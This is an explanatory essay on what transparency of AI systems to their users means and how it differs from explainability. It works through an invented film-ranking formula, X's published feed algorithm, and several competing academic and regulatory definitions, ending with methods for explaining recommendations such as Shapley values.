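# Transparency of AI Systems to Their Users, and What Explanations Contribute to It

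## What does it mean for a user to know how an AI system works?

The transparency of an AI system is the degree to which its operating rules and internal logic are apparent to its users. This definition comes almost word for word from Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's 2020 review of research on human trust in AI, which credits it to Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 review of research on trust in automation. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), a brain-imaging study of people working with an automated teammate, also follows Hoff and Bashir, but refers to the agent's "underlying operation and decision-making". Both versions cover how the system operates in general and how it reaches a decision. Other definitions exist, and *IEEE P7001*, a 2021 paper on a proposed engineering standard for transparency, concludes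 that the literature has not settled on one.

The question comes up because most people use AI systems they did not build and cannot inspect. A recommender system, for example, is software that selects or ranks items for a person. When it ranks films, the person sees only the order. Knowing how the system works could mean knowing what the provider wants the ranking to achieve, or knowing why a particular film came first.

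### Operating rules and internal logic

Take an invented film service that gives every film a score and lists the highest score first:

score = 0.5 × genre match + 0.3 × liking by similar users + 0.2 × paid promotion

Each input lies between 0 and 1. Genre match measures how closely a film fits the genres the user has watched before. Liking by similar users is the share of people with a similar viewing history who liked the film. Paid promotion is 0 if the studio has paid nothing and 1 if it has bought the full placement. The sums for two films are as follows.

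| | Weight | Film A: input | Film A: adds | Film B: input | Film B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre match | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Liking by similar users | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Paid promotion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **0.63** | | **0.70** |

Film B ranks first, although film A scores higher on both inputs related to the user's taste. Without the promotion term, A would lead 0.63 to 0.50.

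Operating rules are what the system does in general: the data it uses, the factors it weighs and the goal it pursues. Here they include the three inputs, their weights and the instruction to list the highest score first, all of which apply to every film and every user. They also include the goal, though the formula does not state it. The service wants to help subscribers find films they like and to earn money from the studios, and the weight of 0.2 is its compromise between the two.

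Internal logic is the process by which the system turns a particular input into a particular output. In the example, it is the arithmetic that produces a score of 0.70 from 0.7, 0.5 and 1, and then ranks B above A.

A user can know either of these without the other. A user who reads on a help page that promotion makes up a fifth of the score still cannot tell whether it mattered tonight, because the page does not show which studios have paid. Another user may learn that B came first tonight because its studio paid, but never find out that promotion is part of the score in every ranking on the service.

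Researchers who study automated aids at work often grade transparency by what the operator sees, and their grades partly follow this distinction. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 study of automated help with threat detection, describes a common scheme with three levels. At the low level, the operator sees the system's intent and basic plan. The medium level gives the reasons, meaning how the algorithm works or why it made this recommendation, and the high level gives an estimate of the system's confidence. Intent concerns operating rules, while the medium level mixes general rules with the logic of one case, which the film example keeps separate. Confidence doesn't fit either half of Glikson and Woolley's definition very well, because the film service could print "87 per cent match" beside every title without revealing anything about how it ranks them.

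### What changes when the system learns its own weights

The distinction hardly matters in practice for a formula this short, because anyone who has the rules and the inputs can work out the logic by hand. That stops being true once the weights come from machine learning, as they do in most large recommender systems today.

The developer of a learned model chooses its goal, such as predicting whether a user will finish a film, and its general form. A training program then starts from arbitrary weights and predicts the outcomes of past viewings. It measures the error, shifts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The developer therefore does not choose the weights directly, because the program derives them from the data.

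This makes the operating rules harder to know, because nobody decided that genre should count for half. To tell users how much genre counts, the developer has to inspect the trained system, and the figure may change when the system is retrained on new data next month. A large neural network may have no single figure for genre. Genre match might count heavily for a user who watches alone late at night and barely count for a household with children, even though no line of code mentions either.

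The internal logic becomes even harder to understand. A computer can still print every multiplication, but reading a billion of them would not explain why B beat A.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts with a real system that resembles the film formula. According to the documentation accompanying X's public code, the "For You" feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from a much wider pool. It ranks them all with Phoenix, a model derived from Grok. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to engage with it, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. The film formula also combines weighted inputs, but in X's system each input is itself the output of a learned model.

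X released this version in January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January to publish the code within seven days, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X's engineers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", meaning nearly all the signals and rules of thumb that people had designed.

In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann considers the code less transparent than it looks. By his account, earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the newer version, a learned model controls the selection of posts. If that model favours anyone, the bias is in its weights, and a person could read every line of the code without noticing it.

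Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that on 13 August 2026 X added the working weights for the different signals to what it had already published, and that copying a post's link is worth forty times as much as a like. The release also covers the filters that keep posts out of the feed, bonuses for new authors and penalties for negative reactions.

These are operating rules, and users can draw inferences from them. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a copied link has weight 40. A 10 per cent chance of a like then adds 0.10 to a post's score, while a 1 per cent chance of a copied link adds 0.40. Anyone who knows the weights can see that the feed favours posts people want to pass on. But the 1 per cent is a prediction from the Phoenix model, and the weights do not explain how Phoenix produces it for this user and this post, so most of the internal logic remains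 unexplained.

### Apparent to users, which is more than published

All of this material is public, but it is not necessarily apparent. Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that anyone may use the code under an open licence and that a little over 36 per cent of it is in Rust, a programming language. The August release made the code base ten to fifteen times larger, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. Most people with an X account cannot learn much from the code, though a programmer with a few free days can.

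PCWPlus also describes a new tool, announced alongside the code, that can show users whether X's systems have limited the visibility of their account or posts. The tool discloses far less than the code base does, but a user who wonders why nobody replies any more will probably learn more from it.

Some definitions of transparency require that the user be able to understand the information. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) defines transparency as a design practice of disclosing information that the particular user can understand. The paper concludes that designers have to fit the disclosure to the person, because people differ in what they can follow. It also holds that users gain more from knowing how the model affects them and which factors drive it than from knowing about the data set. The IEEE draft standard quoted in *Observable and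 Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". The film formula on a help page could fail that last test, since a reader cannot know what "genre match" measures. The sentence "Films move up your list when their studios pay us" would pass it, even though it contains no numbers.

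The word "transparent" can also mislead because engineers sometimes use it for a machine that users do not notice, like a clean window. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 literature review, calls this "seeing-through" transparency and gives the example of a remote-controlled robot so responsive that operators feel they are where the robot is. In "seeing-into" transparency, by contrast, the system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A system can be fully transparent in the first sense and opaque in the second, as when a row of films appears on the screen with no hint that anything has ranked it. Only the second sense matches Glikson and Woolley's definition.

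It also matters who has this knowledge. The film service's engineers know the formula, and an auditor with legal powers could demand it, but neither fact makes the service transparent to its users. *Transparent to whom*, an article from 2018, argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to question what they see. This is a good reason to disclose information to auditors, journalists and researchers, and users may benefit indirectly, for instance when a newspaper reports that paid films crowd the top of the list. But such disclosure supports accountability to the public, which a system can have even if its ordinary users don't know how it works.

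Users also may not want both halves of the definition. *Breaching the Future* (2019) reports conversations with people about imagined autonomous homes, including one that regulates its own temperature. The participants did not expect to follow the system's detailed reasoning, just as they did not understand the workings of a gas boiler, and they saw no practical need to. They imagined something as simple as a thermostat display. Some of the discussion was instead about the system's "agenda" and the "business model" behind it.

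At the film service, that would be the promotion term, an operating rule that fits in one sentence and may well matter more to a subscriber than any account of how the service computes genre match. Still, a single decision by a heating system has little effect on anyone. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software has a stronger reason to want the logic of that decision, and a statement of the bank's general aims would be a poor substitute.

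### Why systems stay opaque

A user may not know how a system works because somebody is hiding it, because the user lacks the training to follow it, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. Jenna Burrell drew these distinctions in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

A company chooses to keep its formula secret to protect it from competitors, to stop people from gaming it, or because users would dislike what they read. The film service could disclose its promotion weight in an afternoon. But the worry about gaming is serious. Now that X has published how much a copied link counts, anyone who wants a larger audience has a reason to ask friends to copy links.

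Publishing a system's code removes the secrecy, but users without the technical knowledge to read it gain little. Plain-language descriptions and education help, as do intermediaries such as the journalists who went through X's files and reported the figure of forty.

Complexity is harder to address because even specialists struggle with it. Burrell gives the example of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining the task might break it into parts, such as finding a closed loop or a horizontal bar. The network's inner units do not divide the task that way, and a picture of their weights shows patterns unlike anything a person would look for. The network optimises over many numbers at once, which is not how people reason. Phoenix is vastly larger, and its own engineers cannot simply read off why it ranks one post above another.

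X's releases removed much of the secrecy but did less about the lack of technical knowledge. Wiedemann's objection is essentially about complexity. In practice, these causes also occur together. A company may be right that its model is too complicated to explain and still be withholding information about a payment that it could disclose in one line.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Much of the research on transparency examines how it affects trust, meaning a user's willingness to depend on a system despite the risk that it is wrong. This is close to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe as the most widely accepted. Lee and See prefer to define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has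 something to lose. Both definitions make trust a state of mind, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following or rejecting the system's output. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to switch it on, and a tired subscriber may play the first film on a recommendation list without trusting the list.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The corresponding errors in behaviour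 are misuse and disuse. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 paper on decision aids, defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

More trust is therefore not always an improvement. Lee and See argue that trust guides how much people rely on a system that is too complex for them to understand fully, so it partly replaces the knowledge that transparency would provide. If the film service's first choice suits a subscriber seven times in ten, a subscriber with calibrated trust expects about that success rate, and a lower one on nights when a studio has paid for the top place. A subscriber who learns about the promotion term may well trust the top of the list less, and would be right to at this service.

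## How does transparency differ from explainability?

Explainability is the ability of a system, or of tools added to it, to give explanations that people can understand. Many writers pair explainability with transparency, and some merge them. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) treats them as a single requirement, defined as the understandability of an AI system together with the information that explains its decisions. Authors who separate the terms disagree about how they differ, so a service can be transparent by one definition but not by another.

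Glikson and Woolley treat explanations as one part of transparency, since an explanation is one way to make a system's rules and logic apparent to its users. Long experience can do the same, as when people learn how a thermostat behaves by living with it. On this view, even a well-written explanation adds to transparency only if users learn more from it about how the system works.

In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) also treat explainability as one of four facets of transparency, and argue that work on explainable AI needs to be complemented. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, had already argued that transparency should cover more than algorithms. Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz apply the concept to the algorithm, the user's interaction with the system, and society at large. A film service could explain every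 recommendation well and still fall short of this broader standard if, for instance, it never told users what else it does with their viewing histories.

### Transparency as a property of the model

Machine-learning researchers more often start from the model than from its users. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and divided what people meant by it into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post hoc explanation concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?" A separate method generates the explanation after the model produces its output, and the explanation can be useful without showing how the model works.

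Lipton looks for transparency in the model as a whole, in its parts and in the algorithm that trains it.

A model as a whole has *simulatability* if a person can, in reasonable time, use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output. The film formula is simulatable because anyone with tonight's inputs can do its three multiplications and two additions on paper. The same kind of formula with three thousand inputs would take too long. Lipton therefore denies that linear models (weighted sums like the film formula), rule lists and decision trees are transparent by nature. A huge decision tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network, even though any single case may take only a short path through the tree.

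*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The weight of 0.5 seems to have one, because genre match counts for half. The inputs must also be meaningful, so a service that listed them as x1, x2 and x3 would fail. Lipton also warns against reading too much into weights. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model accounts for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

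*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on one set of weights, even with unseen data. In 2016, Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Choosing a model that has one of these properties can mean losing another. A linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, and those inputs are hard to explain. A neural network can work with raw inputs that mean something to people, but its training is harder to understand. Lipton therefore rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks.

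Later papers kept these terms but changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Its example is a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. Neither definition includes training, so the film service would be algorithmically transparent in the 2026 sense even if nobody could say where its three weights had come from.

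The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also treats every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. For example, a child with a calculator could work out 0.5 × x1 + 0.3 × x2 + 0.2 × x3 without knowing what the result measured.

Post hoc explanations include sentences written by a second model, images that highlight the pixels that most influenced an output, and lists of similar cases. Lipton gives the example of a recommender method by McAuley and Leskovec that learns to predict users' ratings while also learning the topics in their reviews. The top words of the topics that link a user to an item serve as the explanation.

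Such methods let a developer keep an accurate but opaque model. Lipton compares them with the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may come from a different process than the decisions themselves. The comparison also suggests that these explanations can mislead, because the reasons officials gave for admissions decisions, such as "leadership" or "originality", have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

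The two families also need different proof. An author can show that a model is transparent from the model itself, but an author who offers a post hoc explanation should, according to Lipton, fix a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. Lipton admits that the border between the two families is not absolute. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used simulatability, originally a test of models, to score five explanation methods. It defined simulatability as how well people could predict a model's behaviour with the help of an explanation.

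### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel (2020) defines transparency by what a person knows about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of its algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, with particular data on a particular machine.

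Creel argues that an algorithm, its code, and a particular run can each be transparent without the others. At the film service, a subscriber can know the algorithm from reading the formula without having seen the code. An engineer may know exactly how the code counts similar users but not know what was in tonight's data. Someone who sees tonight's inputs, including the 1 that marks film B as a paid promotion, learns something about this run that they couldn't learn from the formula.

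Faults can go unnoticed at each of these levels. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation in two standard software packages found coding errors that no one in the field had noticed, although the algorithm was well known. In Creel's example of a fault in a single run, cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data. If a court uses software that predicts reoffending from a person's past arrests, and police arrest some groups more readily for the same conduct, the scores reproduce that bias. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this bias, because it comes from how the police and courts collected the data.

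The scheme also lets us say more precisely what is opaque about neural networks. Engineers can trace how each unit responds to an input, at least in a small network, so they know in a sense how the code produces the result. But they still don't know what rule the network has learned, so they lack functional transparency by Creel's definition.

Creel thinks Lipton's definition of simulatability may be too weak. Following one input through to its output does not make the whole model transparent, because that input might be an invalid entry that immediately triggers an error message. To anticipate what the system will do with new inputs, a person needs to know how its parts work together.

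Lipton and Creel also differ over LIME, a method that explains a single output of an opaque system. LIME fits a small linear model to the system's behaviour around that case and lists the few inputs that mattered most. For a diagnosis of flu, these might be sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Lipton classes this as post hoc explanation rather than transparency. Creel acknowledges that the diagnostic system never builds such a linear model, and calls the result an "ersatz explanation". But Creel still thinks LIME increases functional transparency, because it gives faithful access to features that were relevant to the decision. On this view, an explanation added from outside can make a system more transparent, as long as it is accurate.

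Creel leaves out two of Burrell's causes of opacity, secrecy and lack of training, and considers only what makes systems opaque even to skilled people. This limits the scheme's use in a definition centred on ordinary users. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that "transparency" can refer either to properties of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it. Lipton's version is mostly about the system. Creel's is about people, specifically scientists and programmers, and Glikson and Woolley's is about whoever uses the system.

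### Transparency as disclosure

Policymakers usually treat transparency as something an organisation does. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines transparency first as disclosing that AI is in use, whether it makes a recommendation or talks to the user as a chatbot. Transparency also includes helping people understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates, so that consumers, for example, can make better-informed choices. Explainability means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system reached it, in terms that let them challenge it.

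The OECD does not generally expect companies to publish source code or data sets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. A company can explain an outcome by naming the main or decisive factors, describing the data and logic behind it, or saying why a similar-looking case turned out differently. The film service could tell a subscriber that film A appeared first last night because film B's studio had not yet paid. The OECD concedes that explainability can reduce accuracy if developers have to limit the variables to a number people can understand, and that the burden may be greatest for small firms.

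Even here the terms overlap. In the principle, the OECD calls for plain information on the factors and logic behind a recommendation, where feasible and useful, as part of a general commitment to transparency and disclosure. In the accompanying rationale, it treats much the same information as explainability.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover transparency and explainability in separate documents. Their *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) classifies the information that different parties may need about a system. Its final draft has headings for functional limitations, recommended and precluded uses, access to internal elements, and comparison with alternative systems. Much of this information would help a company decide whether to buy a system, but little of it concerns how the system produced a particular output.

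ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), which was still a draft in March 2025, covers methods of explanation. Its table of contents lists both post hoc methods and "inherently interpretable components" as approaches to explainability. Lipton would have put models simple enough to follow under transparency instead.

Builders of recent systems do not agree on what transparency means either. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built and used multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task and exchange messages. Some thought transparency should tell users what a tool cannot do. One remarked that product makers list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. Others wanted developers to see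 the inner workings so they could find faults, and one thought it was too early to aim this kind of transparency at the general public. A sample of 13 people from one company is too small and narrow to show how common each view is. But if asked to make a system transparent, some of these employees might list its limitations, while others might build a log of the messages between its models.

### What, how and why

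*AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, separates the terms by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the questions differently in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust. They write that users need to understand how and why AI makes specific decisions, and they match "how" with transparency and "why" with explainability. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, treats "what happened" as a question for explanations to answer. It distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation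 governs its system, from outcome-based ones, which tell a person what happened in a particular decision.

| Question | NIST | Li and colleagues | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Transparency | Not assigned | Outcome-based explanation |
| How did the system decide? | Explainability | Transparency | Not assigned |
| Why did it decide this way? | Interpretability | Explainability | Rationale explanation |

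These sources use the two terms in incompatible ways. NIST treats a description of how a ranking works as explainability, while Li and colleagues treat it as transparency. For NIST, an account of what happened in one case provides transparency, while the ICO calls such an account an explanation.

NIST's use of "transparency" has also varied. A draft taxonomy of AI risk (NIST, 2021) linked transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. The 2023 framework also defines it much more broadly than "what happened", as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, including matters such as training data and intended uses.

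The words "how" and "why" do little to distinguish transparency from explainability. If a subscriber asks how film B came first, the service can answer that a payment added 0.20 to its score, and the same answer works if the subscriber asks why. Li and colleagues themselves note that neither term has a clear operational definition, which makes it hard to say how much transparency is best.

### Four versions of the film service

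Suppose the film service has four versions. All use the same formula and rank film B above film A because B's studio has paid. The "formula only" version publishes the equation on a page for developers, without saying what the inputs mean or what their values are tonight. The "reason only" version keeps the equation secret and shows "Because you like thrillers" under film B. The "both" version provides the equation page and the line about thrillers, and the "neither" version provides no information.

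The table applies each definition of transparency to them.

| Definition of transparency | Formula only | Reason only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glikson and Woolley: rules and logic are apparent to users | Partly | Barely | Partly | No |
| Lipton: a person could follow the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creel: someone knows the algorithm, code or run | Algorithm | Barely | Algorithm | No |
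| OECD: people learn that AI is in use and how it works | Partly | Barely | Partly | No |
| NIST: information is available to users | Partly | A little | Partly | No |
| Li and colleagues: users understand how the system decides | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |

Given only the formula, subscribers who can read equations learn the system's operating rules but not why it produced tonight's ranking, and other subscribers learn almost nothing. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise this kind of openness in *Seeing without knowing*, observing that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works. The OECD would not normally require the formula, and providing it would not be enough, because the OECD asks for information that is plain and easy to understand.

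Lipton's row may look odd because Lipton treats transparency as a property of the model. A three-term formula is easy to work through even if no one outside the company has seen it, so it passes Lipton's test. X's Phoenix model would fail even if the company published every weight. The definition was meant for comparing models, and it cannot settle on its own what a service owes its users.

The reason-only service comes closest to what Li and colleagues would call explainable but not transparent. Its line about thrillers is partly true, because genre match adds 0.35 to B's score. But film A matches the user's genres better and still came second, so genre match cannot explain the order. The line is a justification, meaning a reason why an item may suit the user, whether or not the system used that reason. Creel credits LIME for giving access to what mattered in a decision, but this line leaves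 out the payment that decided the ranking. A subscriber who wanted to object to the ranking, as the OECD intends people to be able to do, would not know about the payment.

Providing both the general formula and a friendly reason still does not make the service fully transparent. The subscriber cannot tell that a payment put film B ahead of film A, because neither includes tonight's inputs. The service could replace the line about thrillers with "Film B is first because its studio paid. Otherwise film A would be." This explanation reveals both a rule and the logic of tonight's ranking.

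The version with neither meets only Lipton's definition. Adding a notice that reads "An AI system ranks these films" would make it somewhat more transparent under the OECD's definition, which puts this disclosure first. The notice would hardly make it more transparent under Glikson and Woolley's definition, because subscribers would still know nothing about the three factors or tonight's result.

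### Which disagreements affect the design

Some of these disputes are only about words. A service that has to provide both transparency and explanations does the same work whether explanations are part of transparency, as they are for Glikson and Woolley, or something provided alongside it. The conflict between NIST and Li and colleagues also makes no practical difference, as long as the requirement is specific. If a contract obliges the film service to tell subscribers which factor decided a ranking, the service must do so whether the clause appears under "transparency" or "explainability". But if the contract only demands "transparency", one supplier could deliver a record of what happened and another a description of the mechanism, and both could claim to have complied.

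Definitions differ on whether transparency has to lie in the model itself. A designer who adopts Lipton's strict sense has to choose a model that a person can follow, perhaps losing some accuracy, because explanations added later cannot make a network the size of Phoenix transparent in that sense. The OECD's wording allows the designer to keep the network and explain its outcomes. For a large recommender system, the choice of definition affects the engineering more than any other choice.

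Definitions also differ on whether an explanation must give the reason the system actually used. Glikson and Woolley's definition excludes reasons the system did not use, because users cannot learn its internal logic from them. A definition that requires only a "why" that users find easy to understand would allow the line about thrillers.

General information and information about one run also differ in what the service must do to provide them. The service can write a help page once and revise it when the formula changes. To say what decided tonight's ranking, the product must be built to store the inputs for each recommendation and turn them into a sentence.

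Finally, the disclosure approach includes information that a definition based on rules and logic can miss. A subscriber might understand the film formula completely and still not know that it works badly for people who have watched only two films. The film service could disclose this by adding one sentence to its help page. The draft ISO/IEC taxonomy covers such limitations, and some of the builders Naik and colleagues interviewed thought that stating them was the main point of transparency.

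## What can an explanation tell a user about a recommendation?

An explanation can give a user the rules a recommender system follows, the logic behind one recommendation, or only a reason why the item might suit them. Which of these the user gets depends on how the service produces the explanation and which question it addresses. *Justification vs. Transparency* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier research that sorts users' questions into types such as "why", "why not", "how" and "what if". At the film service, "Why film B?" and "Why film B and not film A?" need different answers, and both can be true.

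### Justification and transparency as aims

Research on explaining recommendations to users goes back largely to *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, a 2000 paper by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl. Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the preferences of many other people. Herlocker and colleagues observed that many recommender systems gave users no insight into how they worked.

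Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* lists seven aims for explanations. An explanation may show users how the system works (transparency), let them tell the system it is wrong, or increase their confidence in it. It may also help them make good decisions, help them decide faster, make the system more enjoyable to use, or persuade them to try or buy something.

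These aims can conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff measured how well explanations helped people decide by asking them to rate an item after reading only the explanation, and again after trying it or reading reviews of it. If the two ratings were close, the explanation had given an accurate impression. In their experiments with films and cameras, explanations tailored to a person's tastes gave a less accurate impression, although they may have made users more satisfied.

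An explanation can also be useful without being transparent. In Tintarev and Masthoff's example, "It is a funny comedy" could help someone choose a film even if the system picked it because of other people's ratings. This is a justification, like the film service's line about thrillers. Guesmi and colleagues distinguish justification from transparency, which requires the system to show its reasoning accurately. Providers often prefer justifications because the algorithm is too complex or unintuitive to explain, or because they want to protect its details.

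*Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, by Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, describes how a shop can select an item with one method, then search its sales records for a pattern that fits the item, and display "Customers who bought this also bought…" as the explanation. Tintarev and Masthoff cite almost the same sentence on Amazon as an example of transparency, because they take it to describe how Amazon made the recommendation. A customer cannot tell from the wording whether it describes the system's method or a pattern found afterwards.

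### Similar users and item features

A recommender system has no data on how a user feels about a film they have not seen, so its explanations link the user to the film through something else. Vig (2010), in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, sorts explanations by whether that link is other users, other items or features of the item. Netflix at the time used other items, showing films that the user had rated highly and that other people had liked along with the recommended film.

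The classic method of explaining a recommendation through similar users finds the people whose past ratings are closest to the user's and shows the user how they rated the recommended film, in a sentence or a chart. In a chart that Jannach and colleagues adapt from Herlocker's work, 23 of these "neighbours" gave a film four or five stars, seven gave it three, and three gave it one or two.

If the system predicts the user's rating from those neighbours, the chart shows part of the system's internal logic: the data behind this recommendation. Early collaborative filtering mostly worked this way. Many later systems use neural networks or matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item with a short list of learned numbers. A service that uses one of these methods can still chart a user's neighbours, but the chart is then a justification, because the system didn't predict the rating from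 those neighbours.

If the film service told the subscriber that "Half of the viewers with a history like yours liked this film", it would accurately state one input to film B's score and reveal a little of the logic. But the subscriber would not learn that 60 per cent of the same viewers liked film A.

*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) reports interviews with 12 people who were shown a book recommendation as a network of readers and books, with thick lines for high ratings. Participants who knew something about AI followed the lines to find readers with similar tastes. Some participants thought the picture meant that the system had recommended the book because it was popular. Those who knew least about AI tended to ignore the lines and look for a familiar author or genre. The researchers had not told participants how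 the algorithm worked or how the other readers in the picture had been chosen, so participants had to guess the rule.

Explanations based on item features use properties such as genre and director, or labels (tags) that users have added. *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) introduced explanations based on tags. For each tag, the system estimates how much the user likes it and how well it describes the film. Someone who has given five stars to every film tagged "action" probably likes action. If people who like action also tend to rate *Die Hard* highly, the system infers that the tag suits *Die Hard*. The user then reads, for example, that the system recommends *Fargo* because the film is quirky and they like quirky films.

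Guesmi and colleagues classify these tag explanations as justifications because they show how a film fits the user's tastes without describing the recommender's algorithm. The tags can also be wrong. Vig later trained models to predict how well a tag fitted a film, and the best model's predictions differed from users' judgements by an average of 0.85 on a scale of one to five.

Feature explanations can reveal a recommender's internal logic when it does compare features. *Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, CourseMapper, which recommends YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles to students. Students mark the concepts they did not understand. The system then extracts key phrases from each video or article and calculates how similar the phrases are to those concepts. The explanation lists the marked concepts and gives a similarity score for each recommendation.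 Students can also open a chart or a list of sentences that shows the scores for individual phrases.

These scores come from the same comparison that selects the videos, so they show much of why a particular video was recommended. They do not show how the system works out that two phrases are similar. Ain and colleagues left the "how" explanation out of CourseMapper because most users of an earlier system had found it too technical or unnecessary.

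### Weights and contributions

A service can also give a number for each factor. The weights in the film formula are operating rules, while the terms they produce for film B are part of the logic of one ranking. The largest term is genre, at 0.35, so "Because you like thrillers" accurately describes the largest part of B's score.

But a large term may not make a film stand out, because almost every film gets some points for genre. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes a factor's importance from its influence. In a linear model, a factor's importance is its weight, while its influence on one result depends on how its effect in that case differs from its average effect. If every film matched the user's genres equally well, genre would still have a weight of 0.5, but it would never change the order of the list.

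Shapley values measure this kind of influence. They come from a method that Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. When researchers apply it to a recommendation, the factors are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this film's score and the average score. For a linear score with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a simple formula:

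contribution of a factor = weight × (value for this film − average value)

Suppose that films on the service average 0.5 for genre match, 0.5 for liking by similar users and 0.1 for paid promotion. The baseline, meaning the average film's score, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The contributions for film B are:

- Genre match: 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.10
- Liking by similar users: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0
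- Paid promotion: 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18

They add up to 0.28, the difference between the baseline of 0.42 and B's score of 0.70. Promotion is now the main reason for the difference, because film B matches the subscriber's genres a little better than the average film does, but its studio has paid for far more promotion than average. The subscriber might see these figures as a bar chart or as a sentence like "Paid promotion raised this film's score more than anything else."

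This formula stops working when factors interact. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains the general method as if the factors entered a room in random order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that factor enters. Suppose the film service gave a bonus of 0.20 only to films that suit the user's taste and have a paying studio. Whichever factor enters first adds nothing, and the second adds 0.20, so each factor's Shapley value is the average, 0.10.

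The exact calculation has to cover every combination of factors. Three factors have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so in practice developers estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

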